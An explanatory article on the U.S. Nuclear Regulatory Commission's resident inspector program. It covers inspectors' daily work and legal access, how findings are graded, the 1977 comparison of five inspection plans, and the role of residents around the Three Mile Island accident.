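# The NRC resident inspector program: federal inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

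## Who regulates American reactors and what a resident inspector does

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the U.S. federal agency that licenses commercial nuclear power plants, writes their safety rules and inspects them. At least two of its employees, called resident inspectors, work full time at every operating plant. They live nearby, have an office on the site, and spend their days watching the staff, checking equipment and reading records. In December 2022 the NRC reported about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and reactors under construction. The program began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC web page *Resident Inspector Program*. People often credit the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with creating the program, but the accident happened five years after the trial began.

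### How a reactor can harm the public

A power reactor splits uranium atoms inside thin metal fuel rods, and water flowing past the rods carries the heat away to make steam. The splitting leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel that keep producing heat after the operators shut the reactor down. This heat is about 6 percent of full power at first and still around 1 percent a few hours later, which is tens of megawatts in a large reactor. Pumps therefore have to keep sending water through the core long after shutdown. If the pumps fail, the water boils off, the rods overheat and burst, and the fuel can melt. How much radioactive material reaches the public then depends on two more barriers, the steel vessel and pipes around the core and the containment building around those.

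Part of the fuel in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island melted in 1979. *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report on the NRC (Nilsen, 2026), describes the accident as contained and its health effects as very minor.

Much of the equipment that keeps a reactor safe, such as standby pumps, diesel generators and batteries, is thus normally idle. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs inspections at operating plants, identifies the two results of an extreme external event that are worst for reactor safety as the loss of electric power and the loss of the "ultimate heat sink", the river, lake or sea that finally takes the heat. A standby pump can be broken for months without anybody noticing because it is not in use. Tests find such faults, and a good part of an inspector's job is checking whether the company runs the tests properly and acts on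 the results.

### The company is responsible and the NRC checks

The company that holds a plant's operating license, called the licensee, is responsible for the plant's safety. Its employees run the reactor, test and repair the equipment, and record and fix the problems they find. The NRC inspects part of this work to see whether it meets the rules. That part is small because a plant has several hundred workers and only two or three resident inspectors. The NRC acknowledges that its program covers "only small samples of licensee activities in any particular area".

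Inspectors choose those samples where a failure would do the most harm, not at random. They assume a company that handles its most important items properly has sound methods generally. That is plausible, but a company could look after the equipment inspectors favor and neglect the rest. Inspectors also cannot use a hand-picked sample to estimate how often lapses occur across the plant.

There is also a principled argument for leaving responsibility with the owner, since a regulator who supervises management too closely may weaken the owner's sense of duty. The Three Mile Island accident cast doubt on that belief. An NRC employee made the case for outside inspection, telling Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." This is one anonymous employee's claim, but the NRC's inspection reports offer a way to test it.

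### Residents, specialists and headquarters

Resident inspectors do the work that requires being at the plant every day. NRC policy assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, and a senior resident leads the office. On ordinary weekdays, at least one resident or a qualified stand-in from the regional office should be at the plant, and the NRC tries to avoid gaps of more than three consecutive working days. Residents keep working during government shutdowns. They normally may not stay at one plant for more than ten years.

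Resident inspectors also have to work odd hours. The NRC wants each site to receive at least 50 hours a year of "deep backshift" inspection, meaning inspection on weekends, holidays and weeknights between about 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., at times the company cannot predict. Visiting inspectors' hours count toward the 50. The minimum covers less than 1 percent of the more than 5,600 night and weekend hours in a year.

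Region-based inspectors work from four regional offices and travel from plant to plant. Many are specialists. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2024), an earlier edition of the same chapter, listed what normally fell to them:

- examination of pipes, welds and other components during a plant's service life
- requalification of licensed operators
- large engineering and fire protection team inspections
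- most emergency preparedness work
- radiation safety
- security

Residents did the rest. The 2026 edition no longer includes the list, but specialists still do this kind of work. In February and March 2026, three senior health physicists (radiation protection specialists) from the Region III office near Chicago inspected Palisades, a closed Michigan plant that its owner is preparing to restart. The NRC normally announces such visits beforehand so that the company can have the right people and documents ready, but residents give no such notice.

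Before they arrive, visiting inspectors ask the senior resident about the state of the plant and who will be available. They also go over their results with the senior resident before presenting them to the company's managers.

Headquarters, in Rockville, Maryland, writes the inspection procedures and supplies expertise that the regions lack. A regional inspector with a narrow technical question can call an engineer there and typically gets an answer within minutes or a couple of hours. If the help will take more than 16 hours, a division director in the region and another at headquarters must approve it. In 2026 the agency placed its four regional offices under a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The office is meant to make oversight more consistent across the regions, according to the agency's executive director for operations in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization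 update* (2026). Each region still makes the routine decisions about its plants.

### A working day

The NRC's 2013 picture booklet, *A Day in the Life of an NRC Resident Inspector*, describes an inspector's daily routine. *Plant Status* (2026), an appendix to the NRC's inspection chapter, gives the current instructions in much more detail.

The resident passes through security and goes first to the control room. There she checks the panels for alarms and for valves or pumps in an unexpected position, and asks the operators what happened overnight. She also looks for slow trends, such as a small rise in unexplained leakage from the reactor's cooling system, which may be the first sign of a crack. The NRC wants closer attention once such leakage exceeds 0.1 gallons per minute. She checks whether the plant is in any "limiting condition for operation", a license term that names equipment the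 plant must keep working and sets how long the plant may run without that equipment before the operators must take further action, often a shutdown. Several times a week she reads back through the operators' logs.

She then attends the company's planning meeting for the day, where she learns what work is under way and what can go wrong with it. Every morning she reports the plant's condition to the regional office. Her supervisor there, a branch chief, follows several sites. On one NRC chart of Region I, for example, a single chief covers the resident offices at Hope Creek, Salem, Limerick and Peach Bottom.

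Plant employees record defects, errors and near misses in a company database, and the resident screens each new entry for repeated failures that nobody has connected. She can also compare the entries with what she has noticed on her own rounds. If she keeps finding problems that are missing from the database, the company is overlooking them or choosing not to record them.

To decide what to inspect, a resident inspector ranks equipment using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that estimates how likely each combination of failures is to damage the core. The ranking changes from day to day. If mechanics have taken apart one of two diesel generators, the other may be the most important machine on the site until they put the first back together. The NRC warns its inspectors against relying on the ranking alone, because it does not fully capture the importance of passive parts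 such as pipes, or the risk from external events.

On her walk through the plant, the resident inspector looks for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water, charred cable insulation, scaffolding built too close to a safety system, unlocked doors to high-radiation areas and workers who seem too tired to do their jobs. The NRC asks residents to favor places they have not visited lately, and to ask in advance when normally closed vaults and rooms will open. If operators are testing a pump that morning, she may stand next to it, check that they follow the procedure and read the gauges herself. The NRC prefers direct observation to reviewing paperwork. Workers can also bring her complaints about management, which the NRC handles as formal allegations.

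The NRC budgets 754 hours a year for this general watching at a site with one reactor, 804 at a site with two and 1,114 at a site with three. Split between two residents, 804 hours is under eight hours a week each. Residents spend most of their remaining inspection time on formal procedures. As a rule of thumb, when a single question will take more than about half an hour, the resident should use the procedure that covers it. Residents don't have to write up the general watching in inspection reports, so the public reports cover only part of what they look at.

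### What the law lets a resident do

The inspectors' right to be at a plant comes from section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.70). The regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, requires a licensee to let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. On request, the licensee must also provide a rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heat, light and cleaning, where nobody outside can see or hear them. The suggested size at a single-reactor site is 250 square feet. The NRC supplies its own furniture and telephones.

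Resident inspectors must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The comparison with employees was a compromise, and the NRC said at the time that it had reworded the provision to stress this equivalence because commenters on the draft had recommended it. The provision's meaning was in dispute by October 1979, when Wisconsin Electric wrote to the agency because an inspector had questioned the access procedures at its Point Beach plant. The resulting NRC legal guidance allowed some limits but held that inspectors must otherwise have immediate access without an escort.

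The regulation also requires a company that runs a power reactor to make sure its employees and contractors do not tell others that an inspector has arrived or where she is, unless she asks them to. This rule is meant to let a resident who walks into the control room at 3 a.m. see what normally happens there at that hour.

A resident inspector has broad access to the plant, but she cannot order a repair or a shutdown, and she does not touch the controls. Under the 2026 chapter, she may tell managers whether their actions comply with NRC requirements, but she should not say she expects them to take any specific action. She should not help improve their draft documents or tell them how another company does things, and she may not recommend a contractor. During an emergency, she gathers information for the NRC and stays out of the operators' way. The NRC's inspection procedures do not bind the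 company, and an inspector who tried to enforce them could be imposing a new requirement on an existing license, which the agency calls a backfit and restricts.

Inspectors have one firm duty to intervene, which is to tell the company's staff immediately when they see unsafe work or a violation that could lead to it. They may never let the problem continue in order to collect evidence for a penalty. Binding orders come from the agency. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, the NRC ordered every American commercial reactor to prepare for a long loss of its normal safety systems.

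A resident has more influence than these prohibitions suggest, because managers know that she can call the regional office within minutes, that a violation may appear in a public report, and that the NRC can issue orders.

### How inspectors qualify

Some residents served in the Navy's nuclear program, some worked in the industry and some come straight from college, most with degrees in engineering or science. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) describes how inspectors usually qualify. Candidates begin with self-study, classroom courses and on-the-job training alongside experienced inspectors; the agency has a training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They then normally take an oral examination, in which a board of at least three members asks how they would handle likely situations at a plant. Qualified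 inspectors take a refresher every three years on the reactor type at their site.

A 2023 special inquiry by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that residents in Region II had been inspecting spent fuel storage without the proper qualification. The 2025 audit concluded that the NRC had no adequate way to track who was qualified for what. The auditors sought records for 148 employees and could get none for seven, all of whom had years of technical experience. That sample came from headquarters divisions and regional security analysts, so it is weak evidence about residents.

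A qualified inspector can also be mismatched with a plant. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, David Lochbaum, who once taught at the Chattanooga center, recalls a student who did very well in the course on boiling water reactors, in which the water turns to steam in the core. The NRC promptly sent the new graduate to a plant with a pressurized water reactor, where high pressure keeps the water liquid. This is an anecdote from a critic of the agency, but the two designs have different safety systems, so the student would have had much to relearn.

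### From a failed pump to a graded finding

Since 2000 the NRC has inspected and graded plants under the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which divides safety into seven areas, or cornerstones: events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, emergency preparedness, radiation exposure of workers, radiation exposure of the public, and security. The NRC judges plants by inspectors' findings and by performance indicators that companies report, such as the number of unplanned power reductions of more than 20 percent. Residents check the indicators against plant records. Every plant receives a minimum set of inspections, called the baseline inspection, and plants that do badly receive more. The NRC cut the hours for the baseline inspection in 2026.

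In an invented example, operators at a plant with two pressurized water reactors are running the quarterly test of an auxiliary feedwater pump, a backup that would help remove the reactor's heat if the normal water supply stopped. The pump should deliver 400 gallons a minute, but the resident inspector standing beside it reads a flow of 340.

The shift supervisor declares the pump inoperable, which starts a 72-hour clock in the license. If the company cannot restore the pump in that time, it has to begin shutting the reactor down. The resident gives no orders. She asks whether the other feedwater pumps are available and whether the company still plans to take a diesel generator out of service that afternoon, then calls her branch chief. The matter will clearly take more than half an hour, so she opens the procedures for testing equipment and for judging whether it can do its job. Mechanics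 replace a worn part, and after 50 hours the pump passes a new test, which she also watches.

The pump's failure is not yet a finding, because machines fail at well-run plants too. A finding requires a lapse, meaning the company failed to meet a requirement or its own standard in a way it could have foreseen and prevented. The inspector finds in the database that a technician reported rising vibration in the pump five months earlier. The lapse is that an engineer closed the report without examining the pump, contrary to the company's own procedure.

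The inspector and her managers must now decide whether the lapse is more than minor. The company corrects minor lapses, which normally don't appear in an NRC report. This one is more than minor, so an analyst in the regional office estimates how much it raised the chance of core damage over a year, which is the basis for grading lapses that involve reactor equipment.

| Grade | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual consequence |
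|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | The company corrects it under baseline inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Supplemental inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Broader supplemental inspection |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The most intensive follow-up |

Radiation protection, security and emergency planning do not fit a core-damage model, so the NRC grades findings there with separate decision charts.

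Suppose that losing this pump for a whole year would add 2 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, and that the worn part would have kept the pump from working for the 60 days before the test. The added risk is 2 in 100,000 multiplied by 60/365, or about 3.3 in a million, which is White. If the pump had been unfit for only ten days, the added risk would be about 0.5 in a million, which is Green. Nobody saw the part wear out, so the number of days is an estimate, and the company has an incentive to argue for a shorter one.

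The plant operator gets several chances to dispute a finding. The NRC follows a "no surprises" principle, so managers hear about the problem during the inspection and again at a formal exit meeting, where the inspectors present preliminary results. If the finding may be worse than Green, a regulatory conference can follow. *Preliminary white safety finding at Comanche Peak prompts NRC conference* (Marlin, 2026) relays a trade report of one such case. A leak affected a safety chiller at the Texas plant in August 2025, the NRC sent its preliminary White finding in April 2026, and it set the conference for May 19.

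If the White grade stands, the plant moves to a worse column of the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide how closely to watch each site. Inspectors then conduct a supplemental inspection to examine why the engineer closed the report, whether the company understands the cause, and whether its fix also covers other equipment with the same weakness.

Most findings never rise above Green, and the NRC handles these less formally. Its report on the health physicists' visit, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), contains two Green findings. Sensors had detected raised airborne radiation in a work area on two days in February, and Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) reports that workers did not alert the radiation protection manager as the rules require. The NRC treated both findings as non-cited violations, which it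 records without a formal citation, and imposed no penalty. The company had 30 days to contest them. It told Michigan Public that it had traced the root cause and strengthened its controls and staffing. The inspection ended on March 20, and the report is dated August 31.

The NRC can also investigate an event before anyone has rated how serious a lapse was. A regional administrator may send a special inspection team, as happened at the Dresden plant in Illinois in October 2026. Plant staff had found a corroded connection on a backup battery when it broke during maintenance, according to *NRC Launches Special Inspection at Dresden Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). Routine checks had missed the corrosion, and other plants had reported similar battery problems. The agency sent two inspectors to find out whether the company's regular inspections should have caught the corrosion sooner.

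## The 1974 trial and the 1977 choice among five inspection plans

Until 1978 the NRC inspected almost every plant by sending inspectors from a regional office. The five offices were in or near Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco, according to the NRC's March 1978 report *Revised inspection program for nuclear power plants*. An operating plant typically received two inspections a month, each lasting two or three days and carried out by one inspector or a small team.

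In May 1977 Ernst Volgenau, director of the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement, sent the agency's Commissioners a SECY paper, a numbered memorandum in which NRC staff put a policy choice to them. *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau 1977) fully describes the existing inspection system, compares five ways of inspecting plants, and recommends a full-time inspector at every site. An attached study by his staff explains the reasoning and calculations.

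By the staff's figures, an inspector spent about 25 percent of his time at plants, or roughly 500 hours a year. He spent most of the rest preparing for inspections, evaluating the results and writing them up in the regional office. The same inspectors could not have spent much more time at plants, because any increase would have required them to travel every other week.

Inspectors at a plant spent only 20 to 30 percent of their time watching work or taking their own measurements, or 100 to 150 hours a year for each inspector, spread over several plants. They spent the rest mostly reading procedures and records and interviewing employees. The "project inspector", a generalist who followed a plant and dealt with its managers, was supposed to spend 210 hours a year, or about 26 working days, at an operating site with one reactor. Specialists and follow-up visits brought the total to 820 hours.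 Between visits, the project inspector relied on the telephone to follow events at the plant.

The NRC had chosen this approach deliberately because it believed that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant" but comes from cautious design, sound components and competent management. Inspectors therefore concentrated on quality assurance, the checks a company uses to confirm that its work meets the required standard. For example, if a company requires a second worker to verify the position of each valve, an inspector who finds all the forms signed will conclude that the system works, although the worker may have signed without checking the valves.

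Volgenau considered the existing program adequate, and his staff partly credited its philosophy for the industry's safety record. He did not accuse the companies of keeping false records, but he wanted the NRC to verify more for itself. Critics complained that the NRC inspected too rarely and that its inspectors spent too little time at plants and read too much paperwork while there. The staff also warned that a program that failed to convince the public would stay controversial whatever its technical merits. They added that the new Carter administration wanted stronger federal oversight of the industry.

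### Two inspectors and four sites

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial in June 1974 by moving two inspectors to places from which each could cover two reactor sites. The NRC inherited the trial and ended it in October 1976, according to Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997), a SECY paper by the NRC's executive director for operations.

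The staff reported the results to the Commissioners in March 1977 and judged the idea viable, mainly because the inspectors had made better use of their time. The NRC also knew more about the condition of the four sites. The companies became more attentive to NRC requirements as their contact with inspectors increased, and they spent less effort supporting inspections. Plant employees accepted the inspectors more readily, which gave the inspectors easier access to records and, in the staff's view, made their work more independent. The staff recommended local inspectors wherever three or more operating reactors lay within a radius of about 25 miles.

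They also reported that the two inspectors had suffered no detectable loss of objectivity, the NRC's word for treating a licensee without partiality or antagonism. This is very weak evidence that inspectors posted near a plant stay impartial. If half of them became too friendly with the company, two picked at random would both remain impartial one time in four, so a trial this small could easily have missed the problem. The trial also lasted little more than two years, and the attachments that worried the NRC might take longer to form. Volgenau's staff did not explain how they had looked for a loss of objectivity. They listed warmer acceptance by plant employees as a benefit, but it could equally have been an early sign that the inspectors were losing their objectivity.

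The claims about knowledge are more believable, because it doesn't take a large sample to show that a person who is often at a plant knows it better than one who visits twice a month. But a trial with two people cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the qualities of the individuals.

The trial also did not test the arrangement the NRC later adopted. Its inspectors divided their time between sites, whereas the plan Volgenau recommended would have one inspector spend every working day with the same group of employees.

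### The five plans

The table shows what Volgenau's staff estimated each plan would require in fiscal year 1981, when they expected 117 sites to have reactors in construction, testing or operation. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many extra on-site hours each plan would provide per extra million dollars, compared with the plan in the row above.

| Plan | Staff | Cost ($ million) | On-site hours a year | Extra hours per extra $1 million |
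|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Visits from regional offices (the existing program) | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 | – |
| 2. Inspectors living near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220,000 | 5,500 |
| 3. Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,000 | 38,000 |
| 4. An inspector at every operating site around the clock | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825,000 | 39,000 |
| 5. Plan 3 plus an inspector in every control room around the clock | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320,000 | 36,000 |

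Plan 2 was the closest to the trial. It would place 13 inspectors near 11 groups of neighboring sites, using a 50-mile radius, which the staff considered a reasonable commute. Only 21 of the 117 sites would gain a local inspector, and the plan would select them by location rather than by company performance.

Under plan 3, 133 inspectors would work at the 117 sites. Every site would have at least one, and nobody would cover more than two reactors. The inspectors would take over the general inspection work, and specialists would still travel from the regional offices.

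Plan 4 would treat construction sites the same way, because most construction happens on the day shift. At each of the 71 sites with a reactor starting up or operating, five inspectors and a supervisor would cover all 21 shifts of the week. One of the five would be a radiation specialist and another a security specialist, so the regions could send fewer visiting inspectors.

Plan 5 would add 540 inspectors to plan 3, five for each of 108 control rooms. The staff admitted that this was probably too few, because it relied on inspectors watching a control room attentively for eight hours, and experience suggested that four was more reasonable. Four-hour shifts would require nine inspectors for each control room, which would bring the NRC's inspection staff to more than 2,200.

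### What an extra hour cost

Moving from plan 1 to plan 3 would add 200,000 on-site hours for an extra $12.3 million, or about 16,000 hours per million dollars. Moving from plan 3 to plan 4 would add 450,000 hours for another $11.5 million, or about 39,000 hours per million, more than twice as many.

Much of that difference comes from special teams rather than resident inspectors. All four new plans included these teams, which would travel the country to appraise each company's management and check its work with independent measurements. The teams accounted for 157 of the 222 people that plan 3 would add to the existing program, but only about 41,000 of the additional hours. Plan 2 had the same teams, so the step from plan 2 to plan 3 is a better guide to the cost of the residents. It would add 155,000 hours for $4.1 million, or about 38,000 hours per million dollars, almost the same rate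 as the step to plan 4.

On either comparison, the cost per hour was no reason for the NRC to stop at plan 3. The total cost did matter, since plan 4 needed 263 more people than plan 3, and the staff doubted that the NRC could hire that many without lowering its standards. But Volgenau wrote that the added expense would be warranted if inspectors could use the time productively. He argued against plan 4 on the grounds that they could not.

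The staff counted all the time a resident spent at the site, including time spent on paperwork. A regional inspector did most of his paperwork at the regional office, where it did not count. The staff defended this method by arguing that an inspector's mere presence brings contact with employees and reminds managers of the rules. After leave and training, each resident would be on site for 1,560 hours a year. The staff's workload tables imply that about 470 of these would go to inspections that regional inspectors were already making, leaving about 1,090 for additional observation and everything else in the job.

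The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the young program in *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). Residents told the NRC in a survey that they spent 20 to 25 percent of their time on clerical work. The NRC feared that a company might tamper with an inspector's mail, so it sent the mail to a post office box instead of to the plant. The box could be 25 or 30 miles away, and some inspectors spent six to eight hours a week collecting their mail.

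### Why one inspector per site

Volgenau's staff judged the plans by five qualities in addition to cost:

- **Competency:** whether inspectors know the rules, the technology and the particular plant.
- **Utility:** whether they have the chance to observe the work that matters most for safety.
- **Flexibility:** whether they can pursue a problem until the company has solved it.
- **Objectivity:** whether they can judge a company without undue influence from personal relations, and without becoming part of the company's own system for correcting problems.
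- **Motivation of licensees:** whether inspection keeps a company attentive to its duties without disrupting its work unnecessarily.

The staff described how each plan did on each quality but assigned no scores or weights. GAO later called the criteria "very subjective", which is fair. Plan 4 did better than plan 3 on objectivity, and also on flexibility, because someone would always be there to take up a problem. It did worse on utility and partly on competency, and those judgments decided the choice.

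The argument about usefulness was that companies schedule most maintenance and testing for the day shift, so an inspector who came on at midnight would have little to watch. Good inspectors would find the job dull and might leave. Volgenau argued that one full-time resident could already cover everything important, so doubling the on-site hours again was unlikely to add much confidence.

He estimated in his summary that plan 3 would increase direct observation and measurement by a factor of eight, and that plan 4 would bring only a modest further increase. The factor of eight is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Inspectors were then observing or measuring for 20 to 30 percent of 175,000 hours, or 35,000 to 52,500 hours. Eight times that is 280,000 to 420,000 hours, but plan 3 provided only 375,000 on-site hours for all purposes. Inspectors would have had to spend about three-quarters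 or more of their on-site time observing and measuring. A smaller increase would still favor plan 3 over plans 1 and 2, but would leave more unobserved work that plan 4 could cover.

GAO found in November 1979 that the NRC had mostly given its resident inspectors routine inspections, which consisted largely of reviewing records. One resident complained that procedures of a "cookbook nature" left no time to look into problems independently. In a report to Congress a few months later, the NRC claimed that it already depended less on records because residents were on site and observing the work directly. Both accounts could be true, since a resident could review records and observe work, but only GAO's came from outside the agency.

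The reasoning about night shifts did not distinguish scheduled activities from unplanned events. In the study, the staff wrote that one resident could cover "all key licensee activities", but in the covering paper, Volgenau wrote that a resident could cover all key events. A resident can plan to attend a pump test because the company schedules it, but cannot plan to be there for a pipe break. A lone resident who was on site for 1,560 of the year's 8,760 hours would be present for about 18 percent of events that struck at random times. The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. Volgenau's staff could have tested their claim against the times of day when earlier incidents began, but they gave no such figures.

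After the Three Mile Island accident, GAO still concluded that the NRC did not need an inspector at each plant 24 hours a day. GAO reasoned that one person could keep the NRC informed during an emergency, and that a resident living nearby could reach the plant within minutes. Its conclusion would have been different if the NRC had wanted inspectors to help control accidents. GAO also expected that the investigations of the accident might force the NRC to reconsider.

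Round-the-clock inspectors could also watch for lapses by the night crew, such as inattention or shortcuts, which can happen even when little significant work is under way. The staff came close to making this point when they wrote that a continuous presence would in theory maximize the chance of detecting violations. They set it aside because the NRC focused on how managers controlled a plant, and they thought extra shifts would reveal little more about that.

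The objections to plan 5 were stronger. An inspector in a control room would be useful only on the rare occasions when licensed operators failed to run the plant safely, and would see little of the maintenance and testing elsewhere. Inspectors would also need the training and experience of a senior reactor operator, which the job would seldom use. The staff worried most about responsibility, because in a crisis operators might consult the inspector or defer to her when they should be making prompt decisions themselves.

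### The risk to objectivity

Volgenau acknowledged that, of the five plans, plan 3, which put a single resident at a site, carried the "greatest possibility" of a loss of objectivity. A regional inspector saw a plant's employees for a few days at a time and then returned to an office of NRC colleagues. A resident would work beside the same people every day, and they might be his only professional company and his only friends in the area. He might also be drawn into the company's decisions and, if he helped design a repair, have to judge his own work. Plan 4 required more money and people, but the six NRC employees at a site would have each other for company and could notice if one of them was becoming too close to the plant's staff.

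GAO reached the same view in 1979. It thought a resident would find it hard to stay objective, particularly as the only NRC inspector at the plant or in the area, and might eventually begin to defend the plant against outsiders because criticism of it would reflect on him.

The study proposed eight safeguards:

1. Make the job professionally and financially satisfying, so that inspectors have less motive to compromise themselves.
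2. Select people of high caliber, who would feel professional and social pressure to stay impartial.
3. Check the character of candidates through background investigations.
4. State the standards of conduct specifically and make sure inspectors understand them.
5. Give inspectors clear guidance on their duties and the limits of their authority.
6. Review their work closely, including at the site.
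7. Send regional inspectors and the special teams to the same plants.
8. Transfer residents routinely after a period, or early if one has significantly lost objectivity.

Some of these were ordinary good management, but the fourth led to strict rules. By 1979, GAO reported, the NRC's code of conduct required a resident to be careful about whom his family socialized with, which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were. The family could not regularly socialize with plant employees, even if nobody else in town shared their background. GAO considered the rules necessary but expected them to make residents harder to recruit and keep.

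The fifth safeguard took longer to establish. GAO found that NRC officials disagreed about whether a resident who saw a violation developing should warn the company or wait and issue a citation. Residents must now speak up immediately about unsafe work, which settles the question for the most dangerous cases.

The close reviews and early transfers depended on someone recognizing that a resident had lost objectivity, and the NRC had no reliable way to tell. Several officials told GAO that residents were reporting fewer violations than expected. One resident had reported 14 in a year and another 2. One official speculated that residents were losing their objectivity, while another suggested they were passing the violations they found to regional inspectors to write up. The director of inspection was not sure that the numbers were low, or what it would mean if they were. GAO could not tell either,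 because the NRC had never defined what it expected the program to produce.

The special teams were supposed to provide an independent check by appraising each site about once a year, and the results would also show how well the site's resident was performing. About two years after the NRC created the appraisal team, GAO found that it had evaluated management at only five sites, none of which had a resident, so the resident program ran largely without this check in its first years. The Three Mile Island accident had drawn away much of the team's staff.

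Routine transfer works even if nobody can detect a problem. The study's second reason for it, given under competency, was that an inspector who stayed at one plant would miss the breadth of experience that comes from seeing several. But each transfer removes the person who knows the plant best, and that knowledge was the main reason for having residents. The study left open how long a resident should stay. The NRC first set the limit at three years and has lengthened it several times since.

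As a smaller step to keep inspectors independent, the staff also planned for the government to supply a separate office at each site. The budget allowed $14,300 a year for a leased trailer, utilities, telephones and equipment. The rule that makes companies supply the office came later.

### The Commission's decision

In June 1977 the Commission approved a revised program that would station inspectors at all operating plants and at selected plants under construction. The staff had asked for 125 additional people and $6 million in the first year. When the NRC later wrote its rule on resident inspectors' access to plants, commenters raised the question of a value-impact statement, the agency's term for a comparison of costs and benefits. The NRC staff answered that Volgenau's paper had already met the need for one.

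The following month, *Resident Inspection Program* (Volgenau, 1977) listed the first eight sites for the Commissioners: Millstone Point, Salem, Browns Ferry, North Anna, D. C. Cook, Midland, Arkansas Nuclear One and San Onofre. Cook, in Michigan, already had a resident. The staff had mixed reactor types, stages of construction and operation, and sites with many and few apparent problems so that the NRC would learn from a variety of conditions. GAO later argued that plants with poor records should have come first. It found that the regions had quotas to fill and that some residents had gone to sites where people were willing to live.

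Volgenau described the start as provisional until funding was approved in the budget process. The shortage of experienced people limited the program more than money did. A new employee needed at least two years of training and supervised work before taking charge of a site, so the first residents had to come from the regional staff, and many of them would have to move. The study had estimated that 35 of 98 sites could have a resident in fiscal year 1978, 46 of 103 the next year, and every site by the end of fiscal 1980, but the NRC assigned only 20 residents in fiscal 1978.

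## Three Mile Island and the staffing of every reactor site

The NRC had 18 resident inspectors in place at the end of 1978, according to the *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). Eleven of them worked at operating plants, while roughly 60 sites had a reactor running or in its final tests. Three months later, the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power began at Three Mile Island, which almost certainly had no resident inspector.

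### The morning of March 28, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on a Wednesday, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Other readings misled the operators into thinking that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The water around the top of the core boiled away, and the fuel began to melt.

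The company declared an emergency at about 7 a.m. Its first call to the NRC's regional office near Philadelphia reached an answering service. The office learned of the accident at about 7:45, and headquarters knew by 8. The first inspectors arrived from the region at about 10 a.m., after most of the core damage had occurred.

For the first six hours of the accident, the NRC therefore knew only what the company told it, and nobody could say afterwards how complete that information was. Victor Stello, by then director of the NRC's inspection office, told one of his division directors in *Completion of IE Investigation of Information Flow at TMI* that the Commissioners wanted the question fully investigated. The agency had already taken enforcement action over the accident without settling the question.

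Three Mile Island was not on Volgenau's November 1977 list of the 20 sites that would receive the NRC's first resident inspectors. It would have fitted the criteria well enough, with one reactor running and a second close to starting. The list added Indian Point, Peach Bottom, Hope Creek, Surry, Oconee, Hatch, Watts Bar, Zion, Dresden, Comanche Peak, Trojan and Diablo Canyon to the eight sites already chosen. A copy accompanies Greher (1980), in *Resident Program Report, Mid-September*.

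The second record is a table in the NRC's annual report for 1979, which Denton (1980), then head of the agency's reactor regulation office, enclosed in a letter to a member of the public. It lists the sites that had residents in 1978 or 1979 and omits Three Mile Island. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because the table also leaves out the inspectors the NRC kept at the site around the clock after the accident, but it agrees with the 1977 list. According to the same chapter, by April 2, 1979, the NRC had assigned residents to every operating plant that lacked one and was designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the designer of Three Mile Island.

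A resident office opened at Three Mile Island after the accident. Donald Haverkamp, a regional inspector, said in a deposition in the NRC's files that he was on the office's staff. By September 1980 the office had a section chief and seven inspectors, and Haverkamp was the senior resident for Unit 1.

### What a resident could have done

A resident would have had the best chance to help before the accident. On March 26 workers tested the emergency feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators when the normal pumps stop. When operators needed those pumps two days later, two valves in the pipes that should have been open were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Lights in the control room showed the valves' positions, so an inspector who checked the panels on March 27, as residents now do every working morning, could have seen the mistake. Open valves would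 probably not have saved the core, because it was losing water through the relief valve, but the operators would have had one less problem in the first minutes.

The relief valve or one near it had also been leaking for weeks. The leak heated the discharge pipe, and the company's procedure required operators to shut a backup valve when the pipe became too hot. They had not done so, and on March 28 they attributed the hot pipe to the old leak. An inspector who read the logs regularly might have asked why the backup valve was still open. But the inspector would have had to know the procedure and notice one reading among hundreds, so the leak is weaker evidence than the closed valves that a resident inspector might have helped.

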